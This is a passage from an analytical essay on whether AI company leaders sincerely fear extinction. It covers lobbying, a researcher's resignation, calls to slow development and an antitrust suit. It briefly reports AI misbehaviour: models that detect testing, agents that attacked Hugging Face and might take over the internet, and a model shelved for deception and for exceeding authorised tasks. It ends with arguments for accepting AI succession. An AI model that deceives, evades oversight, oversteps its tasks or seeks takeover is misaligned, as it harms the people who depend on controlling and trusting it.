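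The plans also had support from outside the three companies. Fortune (2026) lists Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the storage company Box among those who endorsed Hassabis's idea. Neither company is known for training frontier models, and both would lose if a few suppliers could overcharge them for AI. Their support suggests that some likely victims of a cartel aren't very worried about one, though it doesn't show that the plan is harmless to competition.

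### The accusers' own interests

Sacks has financial interests too. He co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups, and light regulation would help many of the companies it owns shares in. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still held 449 AI-related investments while shaping the government's AI policy, though Sacks denied that he was profiting from his office. Baker is also an investor. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his financial interest in AI should, to be consistent, dismiss Sacks's objections as well.

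Both would be circumstantial ad hominem arguments. Sacks's stake is still a reason to check whether the laws he complains about impose heavy fixed costs on small companies, and SB 53 mostly doesn't.

People without Sacks's investments or politics have also worried about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in The New Republic, Noah (2026) argued that Trump was a fool to think AI needed no regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design the regulation. From the right, Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needed the industry to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue kept accelerating. That motive is plausible, but Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025.

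### Reading the rule and judging the company

Legislators can mostly tell whether a rule would entrench the leading companies by reading it, without knowing why one of those companies supports it. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would cover a developer only if it trains models using more than a set amount of computing power and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At the invented cost of $10 million, a covered company would pay less than 2% of its AI revenue or less than 1% of its AI research and development budget, depending on which threshold it met. A small firm that adapts models for its clients would pay nothing, so Sacks's objection about custom models doesn't apply to this framework.

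The framework could still hurt competition. A government agency would review the thresholds at least once a year, and Anthropic suggests that it may later make sense to base them on what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it. Lobbyists for large companies could then press for lower thresholds. In extreme cases, the agency could also make a developer restrict access to a model it had already released, which is possible only if the developer has kept the model on its own servers instead of letting the public download it. A rule meant only for large developers could therefore discourage them from releasing the free models that many start-ups rely on.

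Exempting small companies also carries a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that people can download and alter, because these models may end up with few safeguards. A legislator who wants to protect both competition and the public has to decide how much of that risk to leave unregulated, and the answer doesn't depend on what Amodei wants.

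To judge why Anthropic supports a rule, we have to look at its conduct over several years, and the record is mixed. It backed SB 53 when its larger competitors did not. That is hard to explain as a plan to crush small companies, because the law's $500 million threshold mostly exempts them. Anthropic then circulated a bill that would have overridden SB 53 and made dangerous models difficult to block. Its support for SB 53 could have come from fear of a catastrophe, a wish to look responsible to customers and recruits, or both.

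## A resignation from Anthropic and the answer from inside the company

Anthropic's lobbying shows what the company wants from governments, but it is weaker evidence of what the people who build its models believe. In September 2026, several of them described their beliefs publicly, though none spoke for the company.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the whole post. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

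Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, also explained why he thought people there kept going. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he said, understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. Yudkowsky and Soares had guessed that many people in the industry don't deeply believe their own warnings, but Coxon described only OpenAI that way.

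Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, replied, "Jacob is correct here". In the same post, he estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10% and admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted in a personal capacity. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just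 Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

### The suspicion of fear marketing

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, and Nolan reported that it hoped to do so as early as mid-October. OpenAI was preparing an offering too. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, critics again said the two companies were hyping their products to raise their valuations.

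Parts of Coxon's post would work as advertising. He wrote that AI companies would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight", which might well attract investors. The rest would be odd in an advertisement. Coxon said that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would stop the companies from improving what they sell. He also urged researchers at the labs, for whom Anthropic competes fiercely, to ask themselves whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

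Hubinger's reply is harder to judge because he still worked there. A company that wanted to profit from fear would presumably say that the danger was great and that it knew how to handle it. Hubinger said the danger was great but denied that Anthropic knew how to handle it. American securities law also restricts how a company may promote itself before a share offering, so a campaign run through employees' social media accounts would have been legally risky as well as an odd pitch. Some people at Anthropic may still have been pleased with the attention. The same week, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and a suspicious reader could see a pattern.

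We can't tell from Anthropic's public offering whether the warnings raised or lowered its share price, because investors were also worried about the industry's debts and a scandal at Nvidia, as Tangermann (2026) points out in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. The shares began trading on 19 November, and *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The company ended the day worth $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan (2026) in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, well short of the $2 trillion that people had talked about in September.

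Anthropic warned in its prospectus for investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence that its leaders believe this, because companies have to disclose risks in a prospectus, and investors are much more likely to sue over a risk the company left out than over one it exaggerated.

### What each speaker gave up

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had been at the company for four months, and employees' shares don't start to vest, or become theirs outright, until they have stayed for six. Axios' *Scoop* contrasts him with researchers who resigned from other companies, particularly Google, after years there and presumably after their shares had vested.

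Coxon could have had both the money and the attention by waiting two months and posting the same thing. This makes his resignation a costly signal, though how costly is unclear without knowing how many shares he would have received. He also told readers that he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. If he keeps to that, he is giving up years of very high pay, which probably matters more than the first batch of shares he lost by not waiting.

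However, he kept his shares in OpenAI, so his post would have made him richer if frightening posts make AI companies more valuable. But he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility just as it was preparing to sell shares, and a ban of the kind he suggested would badly hurt the company's value. It seems unlikely that someone trying to raise the share price would have chosen to write this post.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, took a risk more closely tied to speaking out. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, putting about $2 million at risk. OpenAI later said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he kept the money. But he didn't know that would happen when he refused, so his refusal is still evidence of his sincerity.

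Kokotajlo's case is in one respect stronger evidence than Coxon's, because he risked his shares specifically for the freedom to criticise the company. He could have left and kept them safe by signing the agreement, whereas Coxon would have lost his unvested shares whatever his reason for leaving, and people leave new jobs for many reasons. Even so, someone might refuse to sign such an agreement on principle, so Kokotajlo's refusal alone doesn't prove that he feared extinction.

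Hubinger, Marks and Benton kept their jobs and whatever shares they held, but they took some risk, since saying publicly that their company has no plan for its central problem may annoy the people who decide their future there. The risk was probably smaller at Anthropic than elsewhere, because Anthropic has always presented itself as the company that worries about safety. Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes the company's recent promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

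It would be a mistake to conclude that the three who stayed are insincere. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an employee who warns about extinction is sincere or insincere. Suppose also that one in twenty sincere employees would quit before their shares vested, but only one in two hundred insincere ones would. These numbers are invented, but they show how lopsided the evidence is:

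| | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee quits before vesting | 5% | 0.5% | 91% |
| Employee stays | 95% | 99.5% | 49% |

Quitting is strong evidence of sincerity because insincere people hardly ever do it. Most people stay in well-paid jobs whatever they believe, so staying is almost no evidence either way.

The decision to stay is better evidence of how the three weigh the danger against their reasons for continuing than of whether they sincerely believe in it. The Next Web suggests that Coxon and Hubinger both considered the argument that stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least, and that only Hubinger found it a good enough reason to stay. Both could be sincere about the risk and still disagree about that argument.

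### What Coxon did not allege

Coxon's phrase about gambling with lives spread much faster than the details of his complaint. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not claim it was fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

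When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he criticized how the company was already behaving, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon objects instead to the decision to race at all. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and that a private company should not make such a decision by itself. He also told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pressing ahead.

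Coxon's restraint makes him more believable, because someone who wanted to damage Anthropic or become famous would have been tempted to add a story about a manager burying a test result. But he was there for four months and worked on making models more capable, not on safety, so the fact that he saw no compromise is only weak evidence that there was none.

Some outsiders accuse Anthropic of more than Coxon did. The Next Web notes that in February 2026 the company dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. It had made that commitment regardless of what its competitors did. Dropping it is stronger evidence than Coxon's resignation for the claim that Anthropic puts the race ahead of safety.

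### Fear in private

Coxon wrote in his post that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear privately. This may be the most useful part of the post for judging motives.

Coxon reports that people sound more frightened in private than in public. If the warnings were a sales pitch, we would expect the reverse, since there would be no reason to keep up the act in private. Axios reporters had a similar impression after months of talking with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who had sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned".

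Marks's remark about seniority is ambiguous on its own. Senior employees usually own more shares, so a critic could say that they sound more worried because they have more to gain financially. But the critic would then have to explain why they tone the worry down for the press, where it would raise the share price most.

Coxon doesn't name anyone or quote what they said, so nobody can check how many people he meant or how frightened they were. Private talk can also be insincere. At a company whose staff pride themselves on taking extinction seriously, a researcher who thinks the danger is tiny may keep quiet, and one who is mildly worried may exaggerate. The reporters' sources knew they were talking to reporters. Emails written before anyone expected publicity would be better evidence. The Musk trial produced some from OpenAI, but nobody has published anything comparable from Anthropic.

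Still, three of Coxon's colleagues backed his account when they could easily have said nothing, so he seems to be right that fear is common, at least among the people he worked with at Anthropic.

### A hundred million views

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days and over 115 million by the time Axios published its interview with him. One person can view a post several times, though some reports treated the views as 100 million people. The count also includes views from people who scrolled past the post or thought it was ridiculous.

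*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the figure with those for earlier resignations. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million in two days. The size of a warning's audience is not a guide to its truth. Coxon's drew about sixteen times as many views as Leike's, although Leike was more senior and was warning about much the same thing.

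Lichtenberg thinks the public had become more willing to listen. Polls found that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who already resented the industry over electricity bills had a reason to share a post warning that it might kill them.

He also cites what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily it comes to mind, so an alarming claim seems more plausible once they have heard it, and some of them repeat it. Journalists then cover it and politicians respond to them, as Senator Ted Cruz did within about two days when he called the risk "scary as hell". The claim seems more plausible at every step, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

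Even sensible people can end up in this position through a related process, the information cascade. Suppose that people look into a claim one after another, that each person's own research gives the right answer two times in three, and that each can see what earlier people concluded. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced trusts their own research. If the first two people say the claim is true, the third has two findings in favour and at most one against, so she says it is true even if her own research suggests otherwise. The same applies to everyone after her, so the conclusion of a thousand people can rest on the research of only two. If the claim is false, there is a one in nine chance that the first two are both wrong and everyone after them repeats the mistake.

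A cascade can spread a true warning just as easily, so Lichtenberg says the size of Coxon's audience does not make his claim more credible than Hinton's. The view that it was all marketing could have spread the same way, among people who had looked into it no more carefully.

The same caution applies to the replies from Anthropic. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work at the same company and have presumably read many of the same papers and argued with the same colleagues. Their agreement with Coxon is good evidence of what people there believe, but much weaker evidence about the danger than agreement among four people who had reached their conclusions separately would be.

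### Belief and truth

In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgement Day would begin on 21 May. He almost certainly believed it. His sacrifice was larger than many that AI researchers have made, but it was not evidence that his prediction was true.

Coxon knows far more about AI than Fitzpatrick could have known about the date of Judgement Day. His opinion is worth hearing because of that knowledge, which he had before he gave anything up. His sacrifice makes it unlikely that he is lying, but he could still be wrong, and so could Kokotajlo.

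A person's sincerity is stronger evidence when he is reporting something he could observe directly. Coxon told Axios that models knowing when they are being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If he is honest, that is probably true, because he worked with them every day. His prediction about the end of the decade could be honest and still wrong, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. The Next Web similarly describes Hubinger's 10% as a personal estimate about something unprecedented, not a measurement. Many serious researchers put the figure far lower.

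Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. This statement got less attention than his percentage but deserves more weight, because he leads the team that would be expected to know whether such a plan exists. He had no obvious reason to make this up, and if he was wrong, the company could have shown it by publishing the plan.

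## Company leaders who ask to be slowed down

Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, so an outsider might ask why the company doesn't stop until it has one. Many critics answer that its leaders are hypocrites. During 2026 those leaders and some of their rivals began asking governments to slow the whole industry down, while their own companies kept building. They argue that a company that stopped alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful.

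### From Davos to November

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Amodei said that he would also like more time, but that America's rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing AI substantially was untenable, because other companies would carry on if one stopped, and authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped.

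By June, Anthropic had moved somewhat away from this position. On June 4 it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories blame the speed of development on "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing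 AI down if that became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The request was mild, and signing it didn't oblige anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, but said the need to slow down might arise "at some point in the future". Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved that evening, has 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures. Some of the anonymous signers may have feared trouble at work, though others may just have wanted privacy.

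Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown without the earlier condition. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking the computers connected to it.

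He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with China. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, he wrote, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

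Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the call within days. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare agreement among the major labs. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, although some Meta employees had signed the July letter. Musk's support is weak evidence of what he will do, because he also signed the 2023 pause letter and launched xAI the same year.

At the end of November, Amodei published a sequel outlining legislation. He wanted the law to block models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model.

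### The argument from competition

The leaders' case for carrying on while asking for a slowdown goes roughly like this:

1. Several companies can build very capable AI, and if one of them stops, the others will continue.
2. The chance of a catastrophe depends on how carefully the leading company works.
3. Our company is more careful than the one that would otherwise lead.
4. So the world is safer with our company at the front than without it.
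5. The world would be safer still if everyone slowed down together, so we should ask for a rule that binds everyone and keep building until there is one.

Someone who accepts all five steps can ask for a slowdown and keep building without being a hypocrite. A driver who thinks the motorway's speed limit is too high may still keep up with the traffic, because one slow car among fast ones can make the road more dangerous. We would call him a hypocrite if he campaigned for a lower limit in public and lobbied against it in private. So Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have made dangerous models hard to block, hurts its defence against the charge of hypocrisy more than continuing to train models does.

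Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would break a promise to slow down even if it knew its rivals were keeping theirs. The problem Hassabis described at Davos is easier, because a company that really would pause if the others did needs only to be sure that they are pausing. Amodei calls outside evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down.

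Some invented numbers show how much the case depends on step 4. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless rival leads and 15% if a careful firm does. If the careful firm is certain to lead once it enters the race, entering lowers the risk by five percentage points. If the catastrophe is extinction, that saves about 400 million lives on average, in a world of eight billion people. A decent person could therefore run a company that he thinks has a 15% chance of killing everyone.

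But a new competitor also changes the race. Its rivals spend more and release models sooner to stay ahead, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. Suppose this adds seven points to the risk, whoever leads:

| | Careless rival leads | Careful firm leads |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's entry does not affect the pace | 20% | 15% |
| The firm's entry speeds everyone up | 27% | 22% |

If the firm had stayed out, the risk would have been 20%. Now it is 22% if the firm wins the race and 27% if it loses, so the firm has raised the risk by entering, even though it is more careful than its rival.

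More generally, if the firm has probability *p* of leading and the faster race adds *d* percentage points of risk, the risk after the firm enters is 20 − 5*p* + *d* per cent. Entering therefore lowers the risk only if *d* is less than 5*p*. A firm with an even chance of leading raises the risk if it adds more than 2.5 points.

These numbers also show why leaving is hard. Once the firm has sped up the race, its founders compare their 22% with the rival's 27%, and staying looks like the responsible choice. So they could be right to stay even if they were wrong to start. But the comparison assumes that the race would stay just as fast without them. If their departure slowed it enough to bring the rival's figure down to 21%, they should leave.

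In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic causes a "Race to the Top", in which its practices make other companies more careful. The table leaves out this benefit. Suppose the firm's example lowers the careless rival's risk from 20% to 17%. If the firm has an even chance of leading, the average risk falls to 16%, and the firm can add up to four percentage points of risk by speeding up the race before it does net harm.

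Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company, and that its record validates the strategy. His earlier one-in-four estimate did not include this comparison.

His supporters sometimes assume a much bigger gap. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic moves quickly and only 60% if another company does. That makes the gap 20 points instead of five, so a firm with an even chance of leading could raise the risk by up to ten points before it did net harm. Another commenter guesses that Amodei would put the risk at "possibly under 1%" if his own company reached superintelligence first. If that guess were right, he would have a very strong reason to keep going. A chief executive who thinks more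 highly of himself will find this argument for building AI more convincing.

### Factual premises and convenient ones

The first step is a factual claim, and it is mostly true. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped tomorrow, its rivals would soon have equally capable models. But this is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the companies slowed down together. He also puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. That would let American companies slow down together by a few months without falling behind China.

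The second step, that care makes a large difference, is harder to establish. Safeguards clearly affect whether people can misuse present models, but nobody has tested them on a superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that present methods would kill everyone whoever used them, the risk of extinction might be 96% with a less careful firm in front and 95% with a more careful one. Almost any acceleration of AI development would then outweigh the benefit of having the more careful firm in front.

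Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei "has to take this position", because otherwise he could not justify Anthropic's strategy. That doesn't make the position false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't need it to be true.

The third step is very convenient to believe. OpenAI's founders set out to beat Google, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a company focused on safety, and Musk later launched xAI. All of them thought they would develop AI more safely than the existing companies, and each new company added a competitor. They can't all be more careful than one another, so at least some were wrong.

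Even a careful company may do harm by making everyone go faster. Its founders have a strong reason to assume it doesn't, because otherwise they would have to consider whether their life's work has made things worse. Amodei touches on this problem when he writes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

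Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could raise standards from second place, it could give up some of its lead and do less to speed up the race. Whether it should depends on how much influence it would lose, which neither he nor Amodei measures.

Amodei's evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals comes from hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This probably has some effect, although Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice to fit in. But if rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its safety practices, they surely also notice when it releases a better model.

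### Karpf's objection

The writer Dave Karpf has spent years critiquing essays by technology executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written days after the September essay, Karpf says that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But he thinks Amodei's worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He cites Anthropic's planned share offering as evidence: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

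Amodei went ahead with the offering in November. That fits Karpf's explanation, but it also fits the argument from competition, since a firm that believes it must stay ahead needs money for computing. A delay would have been good evidence that safety was the top priority, but going ahead is weaker evidence that it wasn't.

Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic", because they would make rivals adopt practices it already has. The argument has some merit, and a general slowdown might benefit Anthropic as well. Karpf describes the company as winning the race, and the leading firm loses least when everyone slows by the same amount. A company that expected to catch up would give up more by asking for such a rule.

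Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the developers' conduct partly to self-deception and partly to how little influence each person has. An engineer who expects the company to replace him if he resigns may conclude that he might as well stay and enjoy the work.

Powerlessness is a better explanation for a junior engineer than for a chief executive. It also conflicts with Amodei's defence that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards, because a company strong enough to do that can also affect the pace of the race. To his credit, he doesn't claim to be powerless, but that makes him more responsible for the pace.

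### What the companies gave up

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that, after safety tests, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, and the newspaper reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company gave up some weeks of sales and prestige, so it did more than talk about safety. But customers don't want software that deceives them, so a firm that cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

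Anthropic kept its September promise to give outsiders access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Dmytro Syzov (2026) describes the terms on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

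Karpf had predicted that such an arrangement would fail. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors only because governments force them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and argues that if they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earned for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

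The first results partly support him. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would have good reason to keep such information secret whether it feared a race or wanted to protect its trade secrets. METR could still tell the public how much was missing, and Anthropic's rivals could use that against Anthropic.

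Anthropic's delay of its next model is its most direct answer to the question of why it doesn't stop. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining the model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", to protect it better from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted this, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic could still sell the models it had already released, so the pause didn't stop its current income.

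One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would spend the six-week pause on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. An outsider can't rule this out. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would expose it. This is plausible, since several employees have already criticised the company in public.

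Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These changes are harder to dismiss as publicity, because a company that wanted only a good headline would probably not take so many skilled people off its main product.

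The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic financially. Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that a safer company was a better investment, or they may have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Amodei could not have known how the market would react, so his decision still carried some risk. But a critic can reasonably say that the delay wasn't much of a sacrifice if investors welcomed it.

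Amodei is right that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race, since it is half of a three-month lead. But in his September essay he wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about a ninth of one year.

The same is true of his proposed speed limit, a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. We would expect this from someone who accepts the argument from competition and will give up part of his lead but not all of it, and much the same from someone who puts commerce first and wants to look responsible without seriously hurting his business.

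Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Stopping would be the strongest sign of sincerity because of how much the company would give up, but so far it is only a promise, and Anthropic would judge whether the condition had been met. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds its own successors. Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke to them.

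### The lawsuit over slowing down

An agreement among AI companies to slow down could be challenged as illegal, which may help explain why companies that want to slow down together don't simply agree to do it. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. For subscribers, an agreement to improve products more slowly is a bit like an agreement to raise prices, because they get less for their money.

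The plaintiffs don't have to show that the leaders were lying about the danger. American courts have long been wary of companies that restrict competition in the name of the public good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that this was no defence. The AI leaders, though, had only publicly called for a slowdown, and it is far from clear that this counts as an agreement.

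Amodei had anticipated the problem in the September essay, where he wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for an exemption. The legal obstacle to a private deal is real, so the leaders have an honest reason to ask governments to act.

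A joint slowdown could also save the companies a lot of money on computing, so they might want one even if they didn't fear AI. Zuckerberg's dissent makes a profitable conspiracy less likely, since a cartel does badly when a large competitor stays out and takes its customers. His dissent also makes slowing down more expensive for the others if they are sincere. Antitrust law doesn't stop any of them from slowing down alone.

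## Leaders accused of welcoming the replacement of humanity

The company leaders who ask for a slowdown say they want people to survive the arrival of superintelligence. A few prominent figures in AI have said it might be fine, or even good, for machines to replace humanity. Some critics suspect that the rest of the industry wants this too but won't admit it.

### Larry Page and the word "speciesist"

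In April 2026 Musk told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that in 2015 he had asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said Page replied "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk called this insane, and Page called him a "speciesist". Philosophers use the word for someone who discounts an animal's suffering merely because the animal isn't human, but Page applied it to Musk for caring more about humans than about future digital minds.

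Musk was under oath, but he was also suing a rival, and the story presents him as the man who stood up for humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it "oft-told". Other accounts support parts of it. In the book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes Page making a "passionate" argument that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal essay, dates that conversation to 2017, but the book came out that year, so Tegmark may well be describing the 2015 argument. He published his account long before the lawsuit. Garrison Lovely, in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, cites several independent sources who say that Page thinks AI could kill everyone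 and doesn't seem to care. In private, Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent this "sentimental nonsense".

It is therefore fairly well established that Page sees digital minds as humanity's natural successors, but less certain that he would be untroubled by everyone's death. The bluntest wording comes from Musk, who was recalling an argument from nearly eleven years earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a report that the argument took place at Musk's birthday party. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports from the trial that Page also predicted AI would bring utopia. By another account of the party, he expected humans to merge with the machines, which is different from expecting machines to kill them. Page doesn't appear to have explained his view in public.

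### The case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has defended a similar view under his own name. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for good results. He won the Turing Award in 2025 and used to work at Google DeepMind. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes a 2015 talk in which he imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

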